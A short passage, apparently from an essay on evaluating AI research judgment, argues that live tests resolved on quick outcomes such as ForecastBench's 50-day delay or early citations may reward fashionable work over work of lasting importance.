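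Having to wait for results pushes live tests towards outcomes that arrive quickly. A new system waits 50 days to appear on ForecastBench's main leaderboard, and a live test of research judgment on the same schedule could measure benchmark results or a paper's first citations. Scores based on these early outcomes can favor fashionable work over work of lasting importance, even when the predictions are sealed.
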